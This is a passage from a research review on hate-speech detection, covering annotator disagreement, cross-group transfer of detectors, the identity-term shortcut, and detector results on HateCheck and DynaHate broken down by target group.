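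Suvarna and colleagues argue that ratings from members of the targeted group should be the gold standard. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity*, also favour raters who identify with the people a comment is about, and describe their ratings as more nuanced than those of random raters. However, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, argues that dividing people into in-group and out-group wrongly assumes that all people of colour experience hate in the same way. Members' ratings may still be the better standard for a post about their group, but researchers who use them need a rule for posts on which members disagree.

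### Language models as annotators

Researchers increasingly use language models to label hate speech, and these models also treat target groups differently. In *Rating the Raters*, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered the ten Measuring Hate Speech questions about 5,990 comments. The researchers kept the hatefulness scores derived from human ratings fixed and estimated how far each model's threshold shifted with the target group. The shift was significant in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group. All nine models had a lower threshold for comments against Muslims, meaning they rated these comments as hateful more readily than the human scores predicted. The threshold was generally higher for comments against gay people. Because human ratings are the baseline, the models may be too lenient about hate against gay people, or the human annotators may have been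 too strict.

Telling a model to answer as a member of a group does not seem to reproduce that group's judgements. Giorgi and colleagues gave Solar, a small open model, the demographic profile of each human annotator and had it label the same posts. Only 65 of the 1,950 combinations differed significantly, compared with 900 for the humans. Where both showed a difference, the strength and direction of the model's bias were almost uncorrelated with those of the human bias (r = −0.105). Solar is now old, and newer models may imitate people better.

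### How firm a "wrong" answer is

Annotators agree far more on some test materials than on others. Fleiss' kappa, which like alpha measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.93 for HateCheck, the set of short constructed sentences by Röttger and colleagues. It was 0.46 for the human-checked statements in *TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022).

These values are easier to understand as the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label. About 68% of the HateCheck cases were hateful, so two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree 57% of the time. A kappa of 0.93 then implies that about 97% of pairs agreed. For ToxiGen, three people rated each of 792 statements. All three agreed on 55% of the statements and at least two agreed on 93%, so about 68% of pairs agreed. Part of the difference arises because ToxiGen had a middle category, "ambiguous", while HateCheck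 had only two labels.

Almost any trained reader would call it an error if a detector labeled "[Group] are disgusting" as harmless. But when a detector labels a ToxiGen statement harmless after two raters found it toxic and one did not, it agrees with the third rater. Individual raters matched the majority label only about 86% of the time, even though their own votes counted toward it. A detector that scores 86% on such labels may therefore be no worse than a typical rater, while the same score on HateCheck would mean many clear mistakes.

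Röttger and colleagues achieved high agreement partly because of how they designed their study. They left out humour, because the people they interviewed did not agree on when a joke is hateful, and they trained their ten annotators. They then dropped 22 cases on which fewer than four of five annotators confirmed the intended label, along with all other cases built from the same templates, 173 in total. The agreement score of 0.93 therefore shows that the remaining cases are clear, and the same agreement can't be expected on real posts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain. On 405 of 950 disputed posts in the test portion, they disagreed only about severity, choosing either "hate speech" or "offensive". A detector that treats both labels as harmful would avoid those disputes.

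A large gap between groups' scores can arise when annotators disagree more about some groups than others. Random disagreement adds noise to the scores for all groups but, with enough examples, should not by itself produce such a gap. In the ratings by Suvarna and colleagues, agreement (alpha) was 0.47 for posts about women and 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people, so a detector equally able to recognize hate against both would probably score lower on the second set. High agreement does not guarantee good labels, because annotators can share a blind spot. The nine models in *Rating the Raters* agreed well on the question about violence (alpha 0.758), but their use of its five answers did not follow the intended order from mild to severe.

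### Hate against dominant groups

People sometimes label the same text differently because they disagree about what counts as hate speech. Even if they agree on the rest of a definition, they may differ on whether it covers attacks on men, white people or straight people.

The case for protecting every group alike starts from equality law, which names characteristics such as sex and race without saying which sex or race. Someone threatened for being a man is threatened because of a protected characteristic, and the average position of men in society does not make the threat less frightening to him. Christians are a dominant group in the United States but a small minority in Pakistan, so a global platform that treated dominant groups differently would have to rank groups country by country. Even within one culture, the ranking is difficult. For *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*,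 one researcher sorted target groups into dominant and marginalised for North America and Europe, and had to put political identities and many mixed identities, such as a dominant race combined with a marginalised gender, under "other". Protecting every group alike spares annotators these decisions and should make their labels more consistent.

The opposing argument is that the effect of the same words depends on whom they target. The theorists Judith Butler and Robin Lakoff, whom the same paper cites, argue that hate against marginalised groups recalls a history of violence and oppression that gives the threat its force, and that insults to dominant groups lack that history. On this view, hate speech is harmful chiefly because it keeps some groups beneath others, and an angry post about men by a woman who has been harassed does not do that. A rule that treats both alike could silence people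 protesting against their own mistreatment. Hartvigsen and colleagues left whiteness, heterosexuality and able-bodiedness out of ToxiGen for a related reason, as they wanted to shift power towards the targets of oppression.

Annotators differ in how they judge hate against dominant groups. According to *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021), the psychologists Roussos and Dovidio found that people low in prejudice saw an act as more of a hate crime, and as less protected by free speech, when the target was Black than when the target was white. In the data that Giorgi and colleagues analysed, non-binary annotators rated hate against straight people lower than other annotators did. Unless the instructions specify how to label hate against dominant groups, the labels will depend on who the annotators are.

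*How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* found that removing hate against dominant groups from the training data did not consistently improve detectors. Whether to label hostility toward these groups as hate speech is therefore a policy choice, and it determines how to interpret a test result. Suppose a detector reads 100 hostile sentences about men, 20 of which call for violence, and flags 40 of them, including all 20 calls for violence. The detector missed 60 sentences if all the hostile ones count as hate speech, but if only calls for violence count, it missed none and wrongly flagged 20.

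| Rule | Hateful sentences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every group has equal protection | 100 | Recall of 40%, with 60 misses |
| Dominant groups have no protection | 0 | No misses, but 40 harmless sentences flagged |
| Dominant groups have protection against calls for violence only | 20 | Recall of 100%, with 20 of 80 harmless sentences flagged |

The same output is serious under-detection under the first rule and over-flagging under the second. Neither HateCheck nor ToxiGen can reveal such a case. Röttger and colleagues' definition covers men, through the characteristic of sex, but none of the seven groups in HateCheck is a dominant one. Some audits report low scores for men or white people, and whether those scores are failures depends on the rule the detector is supposed to enforce.

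## Training on some groups and testing on others

If detectors miss hate against a group because their training data lacks examples of it, a detector trained on hate against one group should do badly on hate against another. Michael Miller Yoder and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested this for ten groups in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*. Their results are for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT and an older kind of detector than the language models that many researchers and platforms now use.

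### Ten groups, ten detectors

Datasets about different groups usually also differ in platform and labelling rules, so the researchers could not simply compare a dataset about women with one about Muslims. They instead drew on four English datasets that cover many groups and record whom each text attacks: Civil Comments (from news sites), the Social Bias Inference Corpus (from social media and extremist forums), Measuring Hate Speech and HateXplain. For each group, they built a collection with equal amounts of hateful text from all four, using texts twice where a dataset had too few. They adjusted the number of harmless texts so that 30% of each collection was hateful, then used 60% of the collection for training and the rest for testing. They trained each detector five times and averaged the scores to reduce chance variation.

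The table gives F1 scores for the "hate" label.

| Group attacked in the test | Training texts for this group | Detector trained on this group | Average of the nine other detectors | Best of the nine, with its training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 27,960 | 70.1 | 25.7 | 39.9 (men) |
| Black people | 17,664 | 78.2 | 34.8 | 48.5 (women) |
| Muslims and Arabs | 13,712 | 77.0 | 28.8 | 42.4 (women) |
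| LGBTQ+ people | 10,544 | 72.4 | 29.1 | 57.3 (women) |
| Asian people | 7,968 | 71.5 | 30.3 | 44.5 (Latino people) |
| Latino people | 7,016 | 68.2 | 33.2 | 49.9 (Asian people) |
| Jews | 5,080 | 79.9 | 35.9 | 57.3 (Muslims and Arabs) |
| White people | 2,328 | 70.6 | 34.2 | 49.3 (Black people) |
| Men | 1,832 | 47.2 | 29.3 | 58.6 (women) |
| Christians | 1,816 | 52.1 | 35.1 | 51.5 (Muslims and Arabs) |

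On average, a detector scored 68.7 on hate against the group it was trained on and 31.6 on hate against another group. A program that flagged every text would score about 46, since its recall would be 100% and its precision 30%. Only ten of the 90 transfers from one group to another scored higher than that. The drop probably comes mostly from missed hate. For example, the detector trained on antisemitic texts scored 14.3 on hate against women. Random flagging would be correct about 30% of the time. If this detector's flags were correct at least that often, it caught fewer than one in ten of the hateful texts.

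Transfer also depends on direction. Training on hate against Muslims and Arabs gave a score of 57.3 on hate against Jews, but the reverse gave only 25.5. Training set size explains little of this. The LGBTQ+ set was nearly six times as large as the set for men, yet the detector trained on it averaged 21.4 on other groups, compared with 32.7 for the detector trained on the set for men. The researchers also doubt that size had a large effect.

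*Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* reports much better results, with transfer between domains recovering 96% of the performance in a target domain. Its data are 100,000 labelled tweets in English and 100,000 in Turkish, spread equally over five domains of hate. The tweets all come from one platform and one labelling project, and a domain can include several target groups, so the training and test texts may have more in common than in the ten-group experiment. A score that includes harmless texts also falls less than F1 for the hate label alone. The two results therefore don't necessarily conflict, but they make it risky to treat a loss of 37 points as typical.

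### Demographic category and social power

Detectors transferred better between groups in the same demographic category. The average score was 42 when the training and test groups were both racial or ethnic, both religious, or both defined by gender or sexuality, and 28 when they belonged to different categories. The researchers then trained a separate detector on each whole category.

| Trained on hate based on | Tested on race or ethnicity | Tested on religion | Tested on gender or sexuality |
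|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 76.6 | 73.7 | 41.8 |
| Religion | 56.3 | 78.5 | 30.2 |
| Gender or sexuality | 48.1 | 48.4 | 70.9 |

The detector trained on race data scored 73.7 on religion data, which is surprisingly high given that no detector trained on a single racial group scored above 39.4 on hate against Jews, Muslims or Christians. Its larger and more varied training set may explain some of the difference. But the researchers also put targets that fit two categories in the collections for both, and they note that hateful texts often conflate Muslims with Arabs or attack Jews as a race. The race detector may therefore have been trained on texts about the same people who were targeted in the religion test.

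The target group's social power made less difference than its category. A detector trained on hate against marginalised groups scored 72.8 on such hate and 61.3 on hate against dominant groups (men, white people and Christians, among others). A detector trained on hate against dominant groups did worse on both, scoring 42.1 and 57.9 respectively. The comparison with category isn't quite fair, however, because the marginalised and dominant sets both include racial, religious and gender groups, so each detector had seen all three kinds of hate. The detector trained on marginalised groups also had 21 times as much training text as the other.

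When the same team removed hate against dominant groups, scores rose significantly on only two of seven datasets. Removing other groups of similar frequency also raised scores on two, so the gains probably had little to do with the groups' dominance. *Hating who?* (Yoder, 2022) suggests that people who know the social context experience hate against dominant groups differently from other hate, but that the wording differs too little to make detection harder.

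### Words and stereotypes that a detector has not learned

Transfer fails partly because hateful texts about different groups use different words. The researchers looked for words that were unusually frequent in the hateful texts about each group. Most were names and slurs for the group, but others came from history, stereotypes or current politics, such as "oven" and "gas" for Jews, "terrorist" and "bomb" for Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people.

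A detector trained without examples of hate against LGBTQ+ people can miss an insinuation about transgender people and bathrooms. If "bathroom" appears in its training data at all, it appears mostly in texts about houses and hotels, so the detector does not learn to link the word to hostility. The post then scores below the threshold and is classed as harmless. The insinuation may have appeared in the underlying language model's pretraining data, but without a label showing that such remarks count as hate. More examples of hate against Muslims would help only if they shared words or patterns with hate against LGBTQ+ people. In the experiment, the detector trained on Muslims and Arabs scored 28.0 on LGBTQ+ people.

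Some attacks carry over from one group to another more easily than others. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly Abusive Language*, separate accusations that a group commits crimes or other evil acts from stereotypes specific to one group. A verb such as "steal" can be used to accuse any group, so a detector could learn it from texts about one group and apply it to another. A remark about belonging in the kitchen is a familiar insult to women but makes little sense about Jews. In samples of implicitly abusive posts from five datasets, accusations of crimes or other evil acts made up 15% on average and other stereotypes 12%.

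### How a group's name becomes a signal of hate

Over-flagging can arise even when a dataset has many hateful examples about a group, if it has few harmless ones. Suppose a training set has 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful. Twenty posts name a certain group, and 18 of those are hateful. A very simple detector starts with the overall odds of hate, 100 to 900, and multiplies them by a factor for each word in a post:

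factor = share of hateful posts with the word ÷ share of harmless posts with the word

The factor for the group's name is (18 ÷ 100) ÷ (2 ÷ 900) = 81. Suppose "disgusting" occurs in 30 hateful and 20 harmless posts, so its factor is 13.5, and all other words have a factor of 1. The odds that the sentence "My neighbours are [group]" is hateful are then 81 × 100 ÷ 900, or 9 to 1, so the detector gives it a 90% probability of being hateful.

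Adding 160 harmless posts that name the group lowers the factor for the name to about 1.2. Only 18 of the 180 posts with the name are then hateful, the same 10% as in the original data overall.

| Sentence | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| "My neighbours are [group]" | 90% | 10% |
| "[Group] are disgusting" | 99% | 64% |
| "[Group] belong in a zoo" | 90% | 10% |

With a threshold of 50%, the detector stops flagging the sentence about the neighbours and still catches the open insult. But it now misses the zoo sentence, which it had caught only because of the group's name. To catch that sentence without relying on the name, it would need hateful examples that compare people to animals. A neural network doesn't multiply factors in this way and can use context. With the original 20 posts, however, it would be right 18 times by flagging every post with the name, so learning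 the context would reduce its training error very little.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this shortcut in a real detector at Jigsaw. The detector, trained to recognise toxic comments on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Several other identity terms, including "homosexual" and "queer", were also more common in toxic comments than overall, but "atheist" and "feminist" were not. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" in the same dataset were toxic, compared with 9.6% of Dixon and colleagues' general test set.

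The imbalance can be much greater in datasets that researchers build around hate. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder calculated what share of the posts naming each of several groups in the Social Bias Inference Corpus was abusive.

| Identity term in the post | Share of posts that are abusive |
|---|---|
| Woman | 67.3% |
| Lesbian | 71.7% |
| Gay | 75.2% |
| Black | 87.2% |
| Muslim | 87.8% |
| Jew | 93.8% |

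A detector could label every post that mentions Jews as abusive and be right almost 94% of the time on this corpus. Wiegand and colleagues explain that deleting the identity terms does not solve the problem because other words reveal the group. For example, a reference to Hitler and gas shows that a post is about Jews, and the remaining posts about Jews are still nearly all abusive.

The same corpus supplied a quarter of the hateful texts in the ten-group experiment, so the shortcut may have affected those results too. The detector trained on antisemitic hate had the highest F1 score on its own group (79.9) and the lowest average on other groups (21.0). It could have relied heavily on the word "Jew", or it could have learned antisemitic references and little else, and F1 scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

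### Remedies that use only human-written text

The most direct remedy is to add harmless mentions of the groups that appear mostly in hateful examples. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that they assumed were harmless. They checked 1,000 texts by hand and found 99.5% non-toxic. For each affected term, they added enough passages that texts containing it were toxic about as often as texts in the whole dataset. They also matched lengths, since toxic comments tend to be short and the detector could otherwise learn that long texts are safe. As a control, they trained another detector with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles.

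They tested the detectors on sentences made from templates, using 51 identity terms, and measured how far the error rate for each term differed from the overall rate:

false-positive difference = sum over all terms of |overall false-positive rate − false-positive rate for the term|

| Measure | Original | Random passages added | Harmless mentions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive difference | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
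| False-negative difference | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The false-positive difference fell by 29%, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary comments, while adding random passages did not help. The difference is a sum over 51 terms and could not exceed 51 for a single detector. The published values are higher than that, so they probably add up all ten training runs. If so, the average gap between a term's false-positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 14.5 percentage points to about 10.4. The sum does not show how much the worst-served term improved, and Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that the rates were still uneven. The toxic sentences they give as examples are explicit, such as a declaration of hatred for a group, and a test built from such sentences could not reveal new misses like the zoo sentence.

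Their error rates also depend on a threshold. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) later warned that the choice of threshold can drastically change such results, and they proposed measures that use the scores directly.

Reweighting changes how much each existing example counts in training, so it needs no new text. In the invented dataset, counting each of the two harmless mentions 81 times would lower the factor for the group's name as much as 160 new posts did. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* tested such a method on three datasets and found that it reduced the bias about as well as methods that add or alter data. But two posts give a detector only two examples of how to mention a group harmlessly, however much they count. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder are sceptical of statistical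 corrections in general, and cite research in which such corrections had very limited success and improving the data seemed a better use of effort.

They recommend harmless examples that resemble the hateful ones, which encyclopedia articles seldom resemble. They suggest, for example, searching for posts that combine a group's name with a negative verb, which would return both accusations and ordinary criticism. Counter-speech could be another source. In a sample of 50 tweets containing the claim that homosexuality is unnatural, they found that 76% reported the claim while clearly opposing it.

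Training on several groups jointly could help a group with few examples of its own. When each detector in the ten-group experiment was tested on its own group, the detector for men scored lowest, at 47.2. The detector trained on texts about women scored 58.6 on texts about men. For Christians, the group with the next-lowest score, the detector trained on texts about Muslims and Arabs did almost as well as their own. White people had a similarly small training set, but their own detector scored 70.6 and no other scored above 49.3, so examples about other groups cannot always replace a group's own. The researchers did not test joint training directly by training one detector on all ten groups and reporting a score for each group.

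Two other approaches try to make better use of existing texts. *THOS* (2023) presents a dataset of 8,300 tweets labelled by target and reports that giving a detector this information can improve its accuracy. In practice, another program would first have to identify the target. *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach* (Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer, 2022) uses separate components for different features of implicit abuse, including the depiction of a group as perpetrators. It reports that the approach works across identity groups and languages, as one would expect if the components recognise a type of attack rather than a particular target.

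### Newer language models

Recent training experiments have focused more on languages and tasks than on target groups. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) trained a copy of LLaMA-3-8B, a language model from Meta, on each of 14 languages and tested every copy on all 14. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes a language model trained to follow instructions for many hate-speech tasks, which often does better than the best BERT-style detectors. Neither result shows what happens when the training data lack one group, because a new language or domain changes much besides the target group. Zhang and colleagues compared training on one group with training on 34, but they used machine-written examples.

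Tests of finished models suggest that the identity-term shortcut has weakened in some. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of the 13 mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. When the researchers compared identical wording across groups, the differences in false positives shrank towards zero, while the differences in missed hate remained. A group's name alone therefore seems to cause few false positives in these models. The missed hate doesn't show that labelled examples were lacking, since such models learn from far more than hate-speech datasets.

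Dedicated detectors can still flag many harmless texts. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested several on text written by language models. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, so only 15% of these flags were correct. That figure also depends on how few of the texts were hateful, so it can't be compared directly with GLM's error rates. All but one of the detectors had trouble with this group.

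### What changes along with the target group

Drawing equally on four datasets makes the ten groups more comparable, but examples for different groups can still come from different platforms within a dataset. The Social Bias Inference Corpus combines tweets, posts from the white-supremacist site Stormfront and jokes from Reddit. Most of the jokes are a question and a short answer, and Wiegand and colleagues estimate that more than 80% are abusive, so a detector can learn to flag the format. If Reddit users joke about one group while Stormfront users denounce another, any drop in a detector's score from one group to the other is partly due to the difference between jokes and forum posts. The four datasets also define hate differently, and equal sampling spreads those differences across the groups without removing them.

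Collections of texts on the same topic from the same period can differ greatly in how explicit their abuse is. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) compares two collections of abuse related to Covid-19. In one, 85% of the abusive texts were explicit, and in the other only 8% were. A detector trained on the first could fail on the second even if both covered the same target groups.

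The same-group scores in the ten-group experiment may also be too high. The researchers describe copying scarce texts before dividing the collections into training and test sets. If they worked in that order, some test texts were exact copies of training texts, which would exaggerate the drop in scores on other groups. The finding that detectors transfer better within a demographic category is less likely to be affected, because it compares only detectors tested on groups they weren't trained on.

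Withholding groups within a single dataset keeps more conditions constant. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (2024) trained on Jigsaw comments about seven groups and tested on comments about Muslims and white people, then repeated the procedure with women and Black people as the unseen groups. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) instead used machine-written posts to vary the target separately from the type of attack. Its unseen targets include veterans, pregnant people and Pacific Islanders.

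Withholding a group completely is harsher than the conditions in most real datasets, which often contain a few dozen examples about a neglected group. To find out how many examples a detector needs about such a group, researchers would have to train the same detector with, for example, 0, 50, 500 and 5,000 of them and keep everything else constant. In the experiment with English and Turkish tweets, detectors retained 98% and 97% of their performance, respectively, with a fifth of the training data, but this smaller set still contained 20,000 of the 100,000 tweets.

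## HateCheck: the same sentence aimed at seven groups

Real posts about different groups differ in wording, platform and severity, so a low score for one group may only mean that the posts about it were harder to judge. HateCheck, a set of short sentences constructed by Röttger and colleagues, avoids this problem by putting the names of seven groups into the same sentences. If a detector flags a sentence about Muslims but misses the same sentence about women, the group's name must have caused the different result.

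### From interviews to templates

Röttger and colleagues first interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American NGOs that deal with online hate. Few had technical training, but they knew moderation systems from daily use, and most had received online hate themselves. They described what detectors get wrong. One explained, for instance, that people phrase threats as statements about what ought to happen because such statements are legal. From the interviews and earlier research, the team listed 59 abilities that a detector should have.

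HateCheck contains 29 functional tests, each a set of short cases that share one correct label and check one ability. The researchers left out abilities that require more context than a single English text, and those on which people disagree. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, including insults, threats, slurs, hate phrased as a question and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 contain harmless sentences, which the researchers wrote by changing hateful cases as little as possible. For example, "I hate [group]" becomes "I love [group]". A detector that reacts only to the group's name gives both sentences the same label and gets one of them wrong.

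Both examples are templates, sentences with a slot for an identity term. The researchers filled the slots with terms for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The 460 templates produced 3,495 cases, and the researchers wrote another 406 individually. After annotators checked the labels, 3,728 cases remained, of which 2,563 were hateful and 1,165 harmless. The researchers dropped whole templates rather than single cases, so no group lost more sentences than another.

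Some tests still cover only certain groups. The 81 cases with reclaimed slurs, for example, concern only Black people, gay people and women. The fairest comparison therefore uses the 421 sentences that exist for all seven groups. According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 325 of these are hateful and 96 harmless. A program that flagged everything would be 77.2% accurate for every group, and one that flagged nothing would be 22.8% accurate.

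### Scores by group in 2020 and 2021

Röttger and colleagues tested their two BERT detectors, one trained on Davidson and colleagues' smaller tweet collection and the other on Founta and colleagues' larger one. They also tested two commercial services, Perspective in December 2020 and Two Hat's SiftNinja in January 2021. The table gives the percentage of the 421 sentences that each detector labelled correctly.

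| Group named in the sentence | BERT, Davidson's tweets | BERT, Founta's tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 25.9 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 |
| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 25.9 |

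The lowest BERT scores must come largely from hateful sentences that the detectors labelled as harmless. The detector trained on Davidson's tweets labelled 147 of the 421 sentences about women correctly. It missed at least 55% of the hateful sentences about women, the figure if all 147 were hateful, and as many as 84% if the 147 included every harmless sentence. By the same reasoning, the detector trained on Founta's tweets missed at least 52% of the hateful sentences about disabled people.

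The two BERT detectors share a design, so their training data is the most likely reason that one failed on women and the other on disabled people. The two collections differ in sampling as well as coverage. Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase and sampled from the tweets of the users they found, whereas Founta and colleagues started from a random sample and added tweets with negative sentiment and offensive words. The definition of hate speech used for Founta and colleagues' collection names both gender and disability, yet the detector trained on it did worst on women and disabled people. This fits Yu and colleagues' observation that groups named only in a definition are often scarce in the texts.

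Perspective and SiftNinja each had nearly equal scores across the groups, but neither did well. Perspective's 80% is about three points above the score for flagging everything. Across all of HateCheck, it caught 89.5% of the hateful cases and wrongly flagged 51.8% of the harmless ones. SiftNinja caught 9.0% of the hateful cases, so its scores are close to those of a program that flags nothing. A buyer who compared only the gaps between groups would choose SiftNinja over the detector trained on Davidson's tweets, although that detector scored higher for all seven groups.

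The scores of about 70% for the other groups are not good either. A program that flagged everything would have scored 77.2%, higher than either BERT detector scored for any group.

### Harmless sentences that detectors flagged

Those points were lost on the tests with harmless sentences. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), Das, Pandey and Mukherjee ran the same tests on GPT-3.5, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time. The table gives the percentage of harmless cases that each detector did not flag as hateful.

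| Test | Example | BERT, Davidson's tweets | BERT, Founta's tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 | 91.0 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 | 41.0 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting" | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 | 59.6 |
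| Reclaimed slurs | – | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 | 75.3 |
| Neutral mention | "I live with two [group]" | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100 | 95.2 |
| Positive mention | "I love [group]" | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100 | 100 |

The detector trained on Davidson's tweets flagged about four in five neutral mentions of a group. This is a severe form of the identity-term shortcut, so the detector may have flagged some hateful sentences more because they named a group than because they insulted it. Perspective passed most neutral mentions but flagged almost all negated hate. It seems to have reacted to a group's name appearing with hostile words, regardless of how the rest of the sentence changed their meaning.

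Each detector wrongly flagged some communities' own use of reclaimed slurs, and the communities affected varied by detector. The detector trained on Davidson's tweets let through 17 of the 19 sentences with a slur reclaimed by Black speakers but flagged all 47 with slurs reclaimed by gay people. Perspective and the detector trained on Founta's tweets both flagged all 19 sentences with the slur reclaimed by Black speakers. SiftNinja, which hardly flagged anything else, flagged every reclaimed slur except the one reclaimed by women.

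Counter-speech remains difficult for newer systems. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three open language models with several definitions of hate speech. All three did worst on HateCheck's test of counter-speech that quotes hate. Averaged over the definitions, Llama-3 got 94% of these cases wrong, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. Among the four 2026 models in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, MiniMax M3.1 Flash still flagged 27 of the 173 cases. Its explanations recognized the sentence as quoting someone but cited the repeated insult as the problem. These errors were spread evenly over the groups, so comparing groups would not reveal them, even though they affect people who are answering hate.

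### Why one detector missed hate against women

The labels in Davidson's collection may explain its result for women. Annotators chose between "hateful", "offensive" and "neither", and labelled 19,190 of the 24,783 tweets (77.4%) "offensive" and 1,430 "hateful". Röttger and colleagues needed two labels, so they merged "offensive" with "neither" as non-hateful, which matches how Davidson and colleagues describe offensive content. If annotators labelled most sexist tweets "offensive", the detector learned from many examples that hostility to women is not hate speech. In that case, the problem is the labels rather than a shortage of examples, and adding more tweets labelled the same way would make the detector worse.

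The results for reclaimed slurs give some indirect support. The detector passed all 15 harmless sentences containing a slur reclaimed by women, so it apparently did not treat that slur as a sign of hate, while it treated slurs for gay people as conclusive. But the detector trained on Founta's tweets passed 14 of the same 15 sentences and still scored 17 points higher for women on the matched sentences. The matched sentences also name women with ordinary identity terms, so how a detector handles the slur matters less there.

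The identity-term shortcut could produce the same result without any mislabelled tweets. "Women" is a common word in everyday tweets, whereas a term such as "Muslims" is rarer and may occur mostly in hostile ones. A detector that had learned to flag the rarer terms would catch most hateful sentences about the other six groups from the term alone, but would miss the same sentences about women. It would also flag harmless sentences about the six groups and pass harmless sentences about women. Splitting the harmless cases by group would show whether this happens.

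Both explanations can be true, and separating them would take an experiment. A researcher could relabel the sexist tweets among the 19,190 as hateful, retrain the same detector and see whether the score for women rises to about 70%. Röttger and colleagues did not try this, so the labelling explanation is plausible but unproven.

### DynaHate: text written to fool the detector

Two members of the HateCheck team also worked on a project that produced much higher scores. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset, often called DynaHate, that annotators wrote in four rounds while trying to fool a detector. The first detector was RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, trained on 468,928 texts from 11 existing datasets. Each round added about 10,000 texts, and the researchers then trained a new detector on the enlarged data for the annotators to try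 to fool next. From the second round on, half of the new texts were small edits that turned hateful texts into harmless ones or the reverse, much like HateCheck's contrasts. In the last round, each annotator focused on one target group.

The first detector labelled about 60% of HateCheck correctly. The last one labelled 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless cases correctly. Vidgen and colleagues give no scores by group, but the overall miss rate limits how many cases the last detector could have missed for any one group. It missed 5% of the hateful cases, or about 130, and each group has between 357 and 373 hateful cases. Even if all the misses concerned a single group, the detector would have caught at least 60% of the hate against it. The detector trained on Davidson's tweets caught at most 45% of the matched sentences about women.

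The researchers doubt that HateCheck was an independent test. In the second round, they gave annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, drawn from the same kind of literature that Röttger and colleagues had used for HateCheck. They found no exact copies of HateCheck cases in their data, but 21 texts matched when they ignored capital letters and punctuation.

Those 21 texts are only 0.05% of the dataset, and the similarity of the remaining text probably matters more. Some annotators in the second round wrote template sentences of the form "[Group] are [negative attribute]". The researchers later banned such sentences because they are too easy to learn, but those already written stayed in the data. When the researchers trained the third and fourth detectors, they counted each text from the second round 100 times, so that round supplied more than half of the final detector's training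 text. Some of the 95% may therefore come from training on similar sentences.

The same detector did worse on harder text. It misclassified 27.7% of the entries that annotators wrote in the fourth round, when they took inspiration from real hateful websites, and its macro F1 on that round's test set was 76. All seven of HateCheck's groups are also among the dataset's eight most frequent targets, with Jewish people as the eighth, so a good result on HateCheck is weak evidence of how well the detector performs on the other groups in the data.

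### Training on the test itself

A developer could also train a detector directly on HateCheck. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) tried this in *Checking HateCheck* to find out what a detector learns from such sentences. They took BERT detectors trained on Davidson's or Founta's tweets and trained them further on part of HateCheck. In one version they held back all the cases about one group, in another all the cases of one functional test, and in a third a whole class of related tests, such as those that involve negation. They did this for each group, test and class in turn.

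| What the detector had not seen | Change after training on the rest of HateCheck |
|---|---|
| One group | Significant improvement |
| One functional test | Significant improvement, but smaller |
| One class of tests | No significant change |
| Ordinary tweets | Significant decline in macro F1 |

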